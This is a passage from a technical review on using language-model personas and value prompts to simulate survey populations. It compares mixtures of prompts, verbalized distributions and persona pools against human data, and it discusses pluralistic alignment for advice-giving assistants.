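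Much of the new personas' advantage disappears if reliability is ignored. On the first survey with Qwen, several of the usual personas matched human correlations about as well as the new ones but answered far less consistently. When the questions were repeated, the new personas' answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 7.4 per cent of cases, close to the 8.1 per cent for people. With the same settings, Gemma's personas were more stable than people, crossing the midpoint only 0.4 per cent of the time.

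The errors are still larger than those between two samples of people, and about twice as large on federal spending. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas did best when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but a simple instruction to hold mixed views did better when they also matched the totals within each party. The model applied each stated departure to every question on the subject, which made its answers within a subject about twice as strongly correlated as people's.

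The personas also reacted too strongly to news stories. Reading a story on a topic moved people's opinions on it by 0.10 standard deviations. It moved the opinions of ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and those of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the adjustments.

### How much the values contribute

Bang and colleagues removed the traits one at a time on the first survey to find out which ones matter. The table gives the typical error in a correlation, converted in the same way, to three decimals because some differences are small.

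| Version | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Without the values | 0.187 | 0.182 |
| Without the departures from the party line | 0.194 | 0.247 |
| Departures equally common at every level of engagement | 0.168 | 0.188 |
| Hobbies and daily routines instead of all three traits | 0.220 | 0.263 |

The values lowered the error by about 0.01 on Qwen and raised it by about 0.01 on Gemma. Redrawing everyone's traits moved the error more than that, between 0.168 and 0.185 on Qwen and between 0.178 and 0.210 on Gemma, so the test shows no clear contribution from the values. The departures from the party line had a much larger effect, at least on Gemma.

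The values may overlap with the other traits. Personas with values and engagement but no departures still did better than personas with hobbies and routines. Bang and colleagues did not test personas with values alone, so some of the gain could come from the values, or all of it could come from engagement.

These results are weaker evidence against value profiles than they may seem. The software drew each value independently, so a persona was as likely to care a lot about achievement as about benevolence, and a persona that cared about tradition was no less likely to care about self-direction. Neither is true of real people. The surveys were also about American politics, where a sentence such as "your views on taxes are noticeably more conservative" nearly states the answer, whereas a model given a value profile has to infer what caring about security implies for taxes.

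Bang and colleagues also applied the same departures as numerical shifts to the answers of ordinary personas, without mentioning them in the prompt. On Qwen, this did almost as well as the full method, with a typical error of 0.18 at 90 per cent of human reliability, compared with 0.17. On Gemma, it did much worse, with an error of 0.26 compared with 0.18.

The departures also work only for the subjects they name. When the prompts stated departures for three of the five subjects, opinions on the other two were still correlated with the rest 1.53 times as strongly as they are among people, hardly better than the 1.55 for ordinary personas. Stating departures for all five lowered the ratio to 1.21. Researchers therefore have to know a survey's subjects before they write the personas.

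A value profile should be more flexible, since values are supposed to guide opinions on subjects nobody has listed in advance. Neither study tests whether value profiles can produce lasting disagreement of this kind. Abels and colleagues use real profiles but do not measure correlations or test-retest reliability, while Bang and colleagues measure both but draw the values at random. A direct test would give Bang and colleagues' personas the value profiles of real respondents and leave out the departures.

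## Whether a match on a questionnaire carries over to behaviour

People who simulate a population usually want to know more than how it would fill in a values questionnaire. A psychologist might want to know whether people who value power give less to charity, and a charity might want to know which values its donors hold. To answer either question with a simulated population, they have to assume that if it reproduces how human values relate to each other, it also reproduces how values relate to behaviour.

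Yehudai and colleagues tested whether a match on a questionnaire carries over to behaviour. They gave their seven models five more questionnaires under every prompt, then compared the links between values and behaviour with those psychologists had found in people.

### Five behaviour questionnaires

Across the simulated respondents, they correlated each of the ten values with each behaviour, which gives a table of correlations $C^M$. If $C^H$ is the same table for people, the score is the correlation between the entries of the two tables:

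$$S_B = \rho\left(\operatorname{vec}(C^H),\ \operatorname{vec}(C^M)\right)$$

where vec writes a table out as a single list. The results below are averages over the seven models, multiplied by 100. H-NP weights combine human value shares with the unprompted model, and uniform weights count the ten value prompts equally.

| Questionnaire | What respondents do | Human data | H-NP | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
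| Charity game | Keep 15 shekels, or give them up so that a partner and a good cause get 15 each | 46 Israeli students | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| Everyday behaviour | Say how often they did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Big Five | Rate 60 statements about their personality | 246 Israeli students | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Donations | Say how likely they are to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 | 45.2 |
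| Prosociality | Say how often they help, share and comfort | 585 young Italians in two studies | 39.1 | 42.2 |

All averages are well above zero, so value prompts carry some information about behaviour. Scores varied a lot between models, especially on prosociality, where Qwen3-235B scored 60.4 with H-NP weights and Llama 3 8B scored −4.1.

Every model did slightly better overall on behaviour with uniform weights than with H-NP weights, by 1.3 points on average, although H-NP produced better value maps for all seven. The models with the best maps were also not the best at behaviour. With H-NP weights, Mixtral had the second-best map but came second to last on behaviour, while GPT-OSS-20B had the worst map and came third. Across all seven models, the map and behaviour scores correlate at about −0.2. Seven models are too few to show that the scores are unrelated, but a good value map does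 not guarantee realistic behaviour.

### Why a high score may mean little

The score ignores how strong the correlations are. If four values correlate with giving at 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 among people, and at 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9 in the simulation, the simulation still gets a perfect 100. A psychologist who trusted the simulation would expect to need about 7 participants to detect the strongest correlation, but the real study would need about 85. Value prompts may well inflate correlations like this, since models follow a stated value more closely than people follow their own.

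The human figures are also uncertain, because each correlation in the charity game comes from only 46 students and has a standard error of about 0.15. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the ten values, even a perfect simulation would average only about 80. The models' score of 77.7 may therefore be close to what a perfect simulation would get with this sample, or it may be partly luck, because the comparison involves only ten values and one or two measures of giving.

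Yehudai and colleagues report 34 of the 35 H-NP results as statistically significant, but their test is very easy to pass. They drew 100 simulated populations of 500 respondents, scored each one, and tested whether the average score differed from zero. If the scores averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average would be 10/√100 = 1, so a simulation with almost no resemblance to people would pass. Drawing more populations would make even smaller averages significant. The test also treats the human correlations as exact.

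A bigger problem is that the experiment measures hardly any behaviour. The Big Five questionnaire measures personality, and three others ask people to report or predict their own actions. A model has no past year to recall, so it can only infer what a person with the stated value would say. In the charity game, the students had a sum of money to keep or give away, while the model only states a choice. The experiment mostly shows that models can predict which answers on one questionnaire tend to go with which on another.

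Some of these links overlap with the wording of the prompts. The benevolence prompt mentions being helpful, and the prosociality scale covers helping. The tradition prompt mentions being devout, and religious organisations are among the nine causes. Yet prosociality and donations had the lowest scores, so the overlap can't explain the results as a whole. Perhaps models trained to be helpful give generous answers under nearly every prompt, which would leave little variation for values to explain.

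### Stating a value or showing a filled-in questionnaire

Yehudai and colleagues also tried conveying the value indirectly, by showing the model the 40-item values questionnaire as filled in by a model prompted with that value. The average behaviour score was 41.5, compared with 59.0 when the prompt stated the value and 55.6 when it included both the statement and the completed questionnaire.

The models differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the filled-in questionnaire than with the stated value (67.6 against 65.6), and Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B did only slightly worse. But Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B all scored below 20 with the questionnaire. The comparison is less precise than it looks, because Qwen3-235B's score with the stated value is 56.4 here but 68.0 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

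Real respondents' value profiles usually come as questionnaire answers. To simulate these respondents' behaviour with some models, researchers would probably have to turn the answers into descriptions first, as Abels and colleagues did for survey opinions.

### Values in free text

The wording of a questionnaire item often shows which value it is about. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, looked for values in free text instead. They ran 33 models under 21 of the value prompts developed by Rozen and colleagues, which gave 693 simulated subjects. Language models then split the subjects' answers into short statements and judged which values each statement supported or opposed. The simulated subjects form a pool of value prompts with equal weights, although the pool mixes differences between prompts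 with differences between models.

The researchers then looked for groups of values that rise and fall together across the subjects. They found five, which they call social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The first four roughly resemble the four ends of Schwartz's two dimensions, but rationality has no obvious counterpart.

Only one of the two main conflicts in Schwartz's theory appears clearly in the text. Risk-taking and rule-following correlate at −0.55, which fits the theory's opposition between openness to change and conservation. But social responsibility and self-competence correlate at +0.16, although concern for others and self-enhancement conflict in the theory. This second conflict might reappear after centring each subject's scores if some subjects express more support for every value.

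The five factors fitted the texts better than Schwartz's values did, but no grouping fitted well. On an index where researchers usually want at least 0.9, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Schwartz's groupings did slightly better on another common measure. The five factors had an advantage because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same data. They did not analyse human texts in the same way, so people's free writing might fit the ten values just as poorly.

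*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The situations range from everyday disputes to dilemmas about AI. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own answers. The study used neither value prompts nor pooling, so its results concern the unprompted model, which makes up 53 per cent of an H-NP population. The table shows how well the ranking of the ten values carried over from one format to another.

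| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| 40-item values questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

Conformity and benevolence led in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Some of the drop probably comes from how the text was scored. The main scoring method found no value in almost half of the free answers, and other methods often gave different labels. The last figure also comes from only 14 model configurations, and the questionnaire does not ask about the situations that the other formats share. But the ratings and choices also produced different rankings, and recording those answers requires no interpretation of text.

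### Stated values and actions

People often act against their stated values, so a simulation should reproduce the gap between values and behaviour. In the study of Reddit dilemmas by Huang, Qin and colleagues, unprompted models had a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.32 between questionnaire values and choices, compared with 0.41 for people. But all ten models made nearly the same choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair.

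Telling the model to hold a value closes too much of the gap, although models in that study picked the matching action slightly less often when told to hold a value than when simply asked to identify the action. The researchers assigned values one at a time and did not pool the answers. They also had language models write each option to express a particular value, so the tested model only had to recognise the right one.

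Prompts can have much less effect when their link to the task is less obvious. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality prompts rather than value prompts. An agreeable persona strongly raised agreeableness on a questionnaire (regression coefficient 3.95), but it had no detectable effect on how often models gave up their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed (coefficient 0.03).

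Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking 11 models about specific intentions, such as playing a card game carefully. They compared answers given in the same conversation as the task with answers from a separate one. They then repeated the separate version with 30 character descriptions. They did not base these descriptions on values or weight them to match a population.

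| Correlation between self-report and behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to other people's opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

When self-report and behaviour are measured in the same conversation, the self-report can influence the behaviour because the model's earlier answers are still in its context. Measuring them in separate conversations is the better test of a simulated respondent. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link to behaviour. A value prompt might do better because it states a motive and not just a character, but neither study tested one.

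Training gives more encouraging results for some values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes training three small models to give low survey ratings to one value at a time, then asking them to judge personal conflicts from Reddit. For five of the seven values with enough test cases, including security and achievement, all three models' judgements shifted in the expected direction. For conformity, all three shifted slightly in the wrong direction, although their survey ratings had changed as intended. The researchers did not pool the trained models, but the same failure in a pool could distort every result that depends on conformity without changing the pool's value map.

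Prompted values may carry over imperfectly partly because of how models process them. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity when they expressed a value because of a prompt and when they did so unprompted. The two only partly overlapped. The part specific to prompts made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in translation, and the part specific to unprompted answers made their wording more varied. This study did not pool prompts either, but its results suggest that value-prompted answers are partly a product of general instruction-following, which would help explain why they exaggerate.

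Advice to users is a harder test, because the model has to weigh several values without a list of options. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models, without value prompts, which values they would encourage in a situation, then had them write the advice. Agreement between the stated values and those in the advice ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, on a scale where random labels score about 0.30. Having the models reason before writing lowered agreement for three of them. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice. If value prompts don't prevent this, a model simulating a power-seeking person could answer the questionnaire convincingly and still write like an ordinary assistant.

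Pooling answers from different models does not supply the variety found in human answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice in 2,262 scenarios and had ten people choose between two actions in each. Where people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers still agreed more than 91 per cent of the time on average, and single answers from ten different models agreed at least 83 per cent of the time. The researchers told the models to commit to one action but gave them no values to follow, so it remains unknown how much of the human disagreement a pool of value prompts would reproduce.

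### What each use still needs

A match on a values questionnaire supports using the model's answers for work close to the questionnaire, such as trying out a new way of scoring it. Predicting behaviour from them requires more evidence.

| Use | What a questionnaire match supports | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out an analysis of value questionnaires | Often enough, if the match covers the averages, spread or correlations that the analysis uses | Repeat the analysis on human answers |
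| Finding which values might go with a behaviour | A list of hypotheses | Measure the links in a new human sample |
| Estimating how strong a link is | Very little | Compare the size of each correlation, with margins of error for people and models |
| Predicting choices with real consequences | Very little | Give people and simulated respondents with the same value profiles the same task |
| Producing advice or text with a human range of views | Very little | Score human and simulated texts by the same method |
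| Predicting what one person will do | Almost nothing | Compare predictions with that person's later behaviour |

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) comes closest to the test for choices. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's gains relative to their own. The researchers put orientation profiles from experimental data in the prompts and had models play a turn-taking game that mixes shared and conflicting interests. The models' choices were closer to people's with the profiles than without them. A similar experiment with full Schwartz profiles could show whether the circle of values adds anything to this single dimension.

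Experiments that vary a situation need a separate check. Simulated participants recover the direction of some effects but can distort their size, according to research cited in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), and they are worse at interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a study of interactions might test whether benevolent people still give more than others when giving becomes expensive.

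Predicting individuals is even harder. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated copies of specific people matched those people only minimally better than empty personas did, and the copies' answers varied less than human answers.

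## Mixtures compared with a single prompt

A mixture needs many calls to a model, but researchers can sometimes use a single prompt instead. They can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, ask once how a typical person would answer, or ask for a verbalized distribution, meaning the percentage of people who would choose each option.

Repeated sampling produces answers that hardly vary, the same weakness that led researchers to use value prompts. The other two methods are more competitive with a mixture.

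### Asking for a typical person

A prompt about a typical Kenyan gives one answer, so it cannot show how much Kenyans disagree. That answer may still be near the middle of theirs, and how near depends on the wording. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four wordings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 combinations of language and country. The first prompt used only the country's language, the second added that the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

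The table shows the average distance between the model's answer and the human distribution. We measure distance with earth mover's distance for questions with ordered options and total variation for the rest.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
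| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Prediction worked best for three models and made no real difference for Claude. Gemini gave usable answers to 79 per cent of the prediction questions and 86 per cent of the role-play ones, so its scores for the two methods cover slightly different questions. The country prompts helped most on religion, gender roles and work, and much less on trust in institutions and democracy.

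Each model answered each question once per prompt, so part of every distance is unavoidable. When people's answers are split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, even the best single answer is 0.2 away from that distribution. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which wording would produce the best pool. Value prompts nearly always tell the model to *be* someone, and the experiment does raise the question of whether it would work better to ask the model to predict how, say, a person who greatly values power would answer. This would be easy to test.

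*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a typical-citizen prompt with pools of personas on eight Korean policy questions. When the model answered as "a Korean citizen", the share choosing the first option differed from the human share by an average of 39 percentage points. The gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with demographic personas and 31 with fuller personas. The pools did better than the single prompts, but guessing 50 per cent on every question would have left a gap of only 9 points.

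### Asking for percentages

Much of the case for verbalized distributions comes from a coin-tossing test that Meister and colleagues ran in 2024. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land on heads, then asked for one toss. The model's probability for "heads" should have equalled the figure in the prompt, but it was often far off. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 tosses or stated the probability.

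The same thing happened with survey questions. GPT-4's answer probabilities were much further from human answers (total variation 0.550) than a run of 30 answers (0.278) or stated percentages (0.229). Adjusting the temperature reduced the error of GPT-4's probabilities to 0.273, but reduced Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. For all five models, a run of 30 answers had a larger error than stated percentages, by 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and up to 44 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Some of this gap is sampling error from using only 30 draws.

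*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on surveys about health, American public opinion and values. It also trained a regression on human answers to other questions to predict the human share for an option from a model's share. The table gives averages for five models, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 80 means an earth mover's distance of 0.2.

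| Prompt | Five sampled answers | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 64.0 | 80.1 |
| Demographic group stated | 64.0 | 81.1 |
| No persona, corrected by regression | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Demographic group stated, corrected by regression | 84.7 | 86.2 |

Having the model state percentages gave an advantage of about 16 points, but a regression correction fitted on just one to ten examples removed nearly all of it. Because the corrected scores are so similar, much of their accuracy may come from what the regression learned about the usual shape of human answers. Stating percentages is therefore most useful when there are no human answers to fit the correction.

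Newer models still give too narrow a range of answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on economic games and personality questionnaires. The general-purpose models predicted averages better than models trained specifically on human behaviour, but they underestimated how much people differ.

### When the percentages and the answers disagree

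A model may estimate that most people in a group would choose one option, then choose another when it answers as a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the top option differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. The paper calls the model's stated percentages "knowledge" and its answer probabilities "behaviour".

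Neither method was clearly better at finding people's most common answer. Both scored about 0.75 to 0.81, where 1 means always choosing that answer and near misses earn partial credit. The stated percentages came closer than the answer probabilities to matching the spread of people's answers. Average entropy, as a share of its maximum, was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer probabilities.

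Verbalized distributions are somewhat too flat, which can produce misleadingly good scores. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 countries and regions, to the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B gave, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, so almost any flat distribution would match them well.

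Liu and colleagues combine the two distributions into what they call a balanced distribution:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{answer}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

This mixture combines two ways of questioning one model, not different simulated people. The method chooses the weight $w$ to keep $D$ close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever the model's most likely answer is not the top option in $D$. Suppose the answer probabilities are 10, 80, 10 and 0 per cent, and the stated percentages are 40, 30, 20 and 10. With $w = 0.2$, the result is 34, 40, 18 and 8 per cent. The second option now ranks first, as it does in the answer probabilities, and the distribution is still fairly flat.

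Across six models and three sets of questions, the balanced distribution's top option matched the model's own answer 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.6 per cent for stated percentages alone. Its total variation distance from human answers was larger, at 0.338 against 0.288. Its entropy was almost the same as that of human answers (0.73 against 0.75), although the method is not designed to achieve this.

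Someone who wants to know what people think has no reason to accept a larger error so that the result agrees with the model's own answers. That agreement matters for simulating people, because a high score for verbalized percentages is weak evidence of how the simulated people will answer.

### Pools of personas against stated percentages

No study seems to compare a weighted mixture of value prompts with a verbalized distribution on the same human answers. The closest is *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026), which turned 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey into short descriptions of their demographics and values. In each of four invented scenarios, the model answered as 40 of these people, choosing one option for each. The most popular option received 69 per cent of the choices on average. When the model instead stated percentages for the whole population,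 its top option had 36 per cent.

The experiment shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right, because no real people answered these scenarios. Özkan's tests on real survey questions suggest that answers vary too little with ordinary silicon sampling and too much when the model states percentages. Stating percentages reduced total variation distance from the human answers by 0.07 to 0.10 in three model families, compared with silicon sampling. But the standard deviation rose from about half the human level to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that level. A correction that narrows the distribution without changing its average, much like the one Abels and colleagues use to widen theirs, lowered the standard deviation to 1.11 times the human level and improved the match further.

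Özkan also tried to recover the result of a past Turkish election from respondents' values. The pooled characters gave the largest party 88 per cent of the vote instead of the actual 42.6, while the verbalized distribution had a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the actual result. But the result was well known before the model's training ended, so the model had probably memorized it. The values in the survey also couldn't separate the supporters of two ideologically distinct parties, and no choice of weights could have fixed this.

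In these tests, each character picked one option. The comparison would be fairer if every persona stated percentages too, as in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, which used groups of 30. Those personas were drawn from film reviews, shopping histories or other surveys, or invented by the model, and were not value prompts. On the General Social Survey, their total variation was between 0.160 and 0.192. Thirty runs of a prompt that gave only one fact about the group, such as "You are Male", had a lower total variation of 0.151.

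Personas did better than this simple prompt when the researchers built them from the respondents' true demographics and 80 per cent of the survey's own questions, but the improvement was only 0.008 to 0.020 in three repetitions. This suggests that when a model is already stating percentages, a pool of personas makes the totals little more accurate unless the personas contain a lot of information about the respondents.

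### Personas help most where people disagree

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas help more on some questions than on others. They took 20 questions from each of two American and two German surveys. Half of the questions had very little disagreement and half had a great deal. For example, nearly everyone agrees that terrorism is not justifiable, but Americans are deeply divided on whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong.

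Six open models answered once for every real respondent, with a persona made of five of that respondent's other survey answers, and equally often with no persona. Personas gave a better match overall, whichever of six methods the researchers used to choose the five answers. With personas, the match was better on the contested questions than on the others, and without personas it was better on the others. Most exceptions to this pattern were on the German General Social Survey.

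Part of this pattern follows from the measure. Here are the Jensen-Shannon distances for two simple strategies on a yes-or-no question:

| Human answers | Always giving the majority's answer | Tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.56 | 0 |

Spreading out a model's answers, even at random, will help on contested questions and do harm where people agree. Fröhling and colleagues also found that personas worked best when they contained the answers that correlated most strongly with the target question in the human data, and worse when a language model chose which answers to include. Random spread can't explain this difference, which was larger on contested questions, so the personas must have supplied real information about who disagrees with whom.

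Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier research on text annotation that found the opposite, with personas working better where annotators agreed. The new study also leaves out questions with moderate disagreement, and its personas mix attitudes with facts about people's lives. Still, it supports using a mixture for questions such as how important religious custom is, and a plain prompt where nearly everyone agrees.

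Researchers without human data could first ask the model for percentages and then run a mixture only on the questions that look contested. This approach seems untested, and its main risk is that some questions will look more contested than they are because verbalized distributions are too flat.

### Counting the calls

With $V$ prompts, $R$ repeats and $Q$ questions, a mixture takes $V \times R \times Q$ calls if the model answers each question separately. The table applies this to a 40-item questionnaire with ten value prompts and the unprompted model.

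| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution, once per question | 40 |
| Verbalized distribution, average of three | 120 |
| Eleven prompts, with answer probabilities read directly | 440 |
| Eleven prompts, 100 complete questionnaires each | 1,100 |
| Eleven prompts, 100 separate answers to each question | 44,000 |

Personas based on individual respondents require even more model calls. For the American part of the World Values Survey, Fröhling and colleagues needed 51,920 calls for each model and persona type, because 2,596 simulated respondents each answered 20 questions.

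A mixture becomes more competitive when a study covers many populations. The study can reuse the mixture's stored answers for every country and change only the weights, while a verbalized distribution needs new calls for each country. At 40 calls per country, a verbalized distribution for eleven countries takes 440 calls, as many as a mixture with probabilities. Reusing the answers assumes that people with the same values answer alike in every country, but a Swedish traditionalist and a Jordanian one may not.

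Cost will rarely determine which method to use for a single survey, because even the larger systems described earlier cost a few dollars to run. It matters more for agents that each have to make thousands of decisions, or for a researcher who wants to try many versions of a questionnaire.

### What only a mixture supplies

Percentages for each question don't show how one person's answers relate to each other, and answers drawn separately from them are uncorrelated. A researcher could also ask the model for the correlations, but 40 questions make 780 pairs, and correlations stated separately may be incompatible. For example, if answers to questions A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do answers to B and C, then answers to A and C cannot correlate at −0.5. Simulated respondents avoid this problem because the correlations in any set of completed questionnaires are compatible, though they may not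 match those in human data.

Özkan proposes a compromise that needs only one model call per scenario. The model outputs percentages for the population, and software then assigns each character an answer based on those percentages and the character's profile. This produces individual answers with a realistic total. But the correlations now depend on the rule that links profiles to answers, and Özkan does not compare them with human ones.

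A mixture is hardest to replace when the output is open-ended text. A verbalized distribution can estimate that 30 per cent of people would object to a new policy, but not how they would word their objections. Using a separate prompt for each value can produce the objections of someone who cares about security and of someone who cares about equality. Separate prompts also make the results easier to check, because a researcher can trace an odd answer to the prompt that produced it.

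### Answering users in a population's proportions

An assistant that gives advice has a different task, since its answer goes to one person who may act on it. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can take account of disagreement. The table applies them to a question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In this invented example, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

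| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer about the streets | How value prompts could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | One of the three positions, in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of conversations | Draw a prompt according to population weights |
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | All three positions | Run all the prompts and combine their answers |
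| Steerable | Faithfully follows a given perspective | The position that fits, say, a concern for people with limited mobility | Use only the prompt with that perspective |

The second kind is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it, though not conclusively, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

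The case for distributional pluralism is strongest when one assistant answers many people. If a million people ask about car-free streets and the assistant always gives the most popular answer, they all get the view held by half the population. Research cited by Sorensen and colleagues shows that opinionated advice from language models influences people's judgements, so this could reduce existing disagreement. Giving each answer in proportion to its popularity would present the case for no change to 200,000 of these people, and no company would have to decide which opinion is best.

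But the chosen proportions would also reproduce a population's prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a harmful view would come up more often the more people held it. Even a view held by one person in twenty would reach 50,000 of the million users. Developers could remove unacceptable answers and scale up the rest, but then they would be judging opinions again. They also have to choose the population, and the choice isn't obvious for an assistant with users all over the world. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how common each answer is.

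The individual user has a stronger complaint. Suppose users' own views are split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the assistant draws its answer from the same distribution. The chance that it matches the user's view is

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

Always giving the most popular answer would match the user's opinion 50 per cent of the time. A user who wants advice that suits their priorities is therefore worse off with a randomly drawn answer, although good advice has other aims besides matching the user's opinion. Wu and Bodhwani make the more general point that a good fit to a population does not guarantee an appropriate answer for any particular user.

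Drawing prompts at random also makes an assistant unpredictable. In the example, a user who asks the same question in two conversations has a 62 per cent chance of getting different positions. An assistant that drew a new value for every decision could book a cautious holiday and then recommend a reckless investment. Keeping one prompt for each user would make the advice consistent, but a random draw would then permanently determine whose values that user hears. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour, and they mostly suggest using distributional pluralism for simulations and survey research.

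### Showing several views or following the user's values

If the assistant presents several views, what a user sees doesn't depend on a single random draw. A pool of value prompts is a natural way to find these views, but weighting the prompts by population is wrong here, because 50 random draws have an 8 per cent chance of missing a view that 5 per cent of people hold. Running each prompt a few times makes uncommon values much more likely to appear.

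It is hard to decide which positions to include. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a fringe position appears next to a well-supported one as if they were equals. They suggest stating how much support each answer has. A verbalized distribution could provide the figures, but these distributions tend to be too flat, so it would probably exaggerate the support for unpopular views. Listing positions also doesn't help when the assistant has to act, for example by choosing one of two flights.

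Following the user's own values avoids this problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested this approach in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, using 152 value profiles from Americans who had filled in the 57-item questionnaire. The models gave advice on dilemmas in which values conflict. About a quarter of the personal advice requests in a sample of real conversations contained such a dilemma.

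The method does not use the whole profile for every question. A language model first rates how relevant each of the nineteen values is to the dilemma, with $r_v$ equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies this by the user's centred score $u_v$:

$$s_v = u_v\,r_v$$

The prompt then includes an instruction to favour the two values with the highest results. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from their ageing parents. Caring has a score of 1.2 and a relevance of 1, self-direction has 0.9 and 0.5, and achievement has 0.4 and 1. The results are 1.2, 0.45 and 0.4, so the advice should favour caring and self-direction. The prompt also names relevant values that matter little to the user, so the model gives them less weight.

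The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The match is the rank correlation between the user's values and the values another language model found in the advice.

| Information about the user | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
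| Selected values, plus training for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics did not help, and two well-chosen values worked better than all nineteen. The method was least successful for people who put power or achievement first, probably because these priorities conflict with the model's usual cautious and considerate advice. Human readers noticed less of a change than the scores suggest. When the prompt named the selected values, readers' ratings of how strongly the advice expressed them rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Readers also rated the specially trained model's reasoning at 3.88, higher than the automatic judge did.

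Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether the advice reflected the user's values, not whether it was good. For example, someone who puts achievement first may most need to hear how a new job would affect their family. An assistant could lead with the user's priorities and then mention what people with other values would say, but the study did not test this.

The method also requires the assistant to keep a record of what matters most to each user, which is sensitive information. Advice that appeals to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use the same profiles to manipulate users. They say the method should be used only with informed consent that users can withdraw, and suggest telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values.
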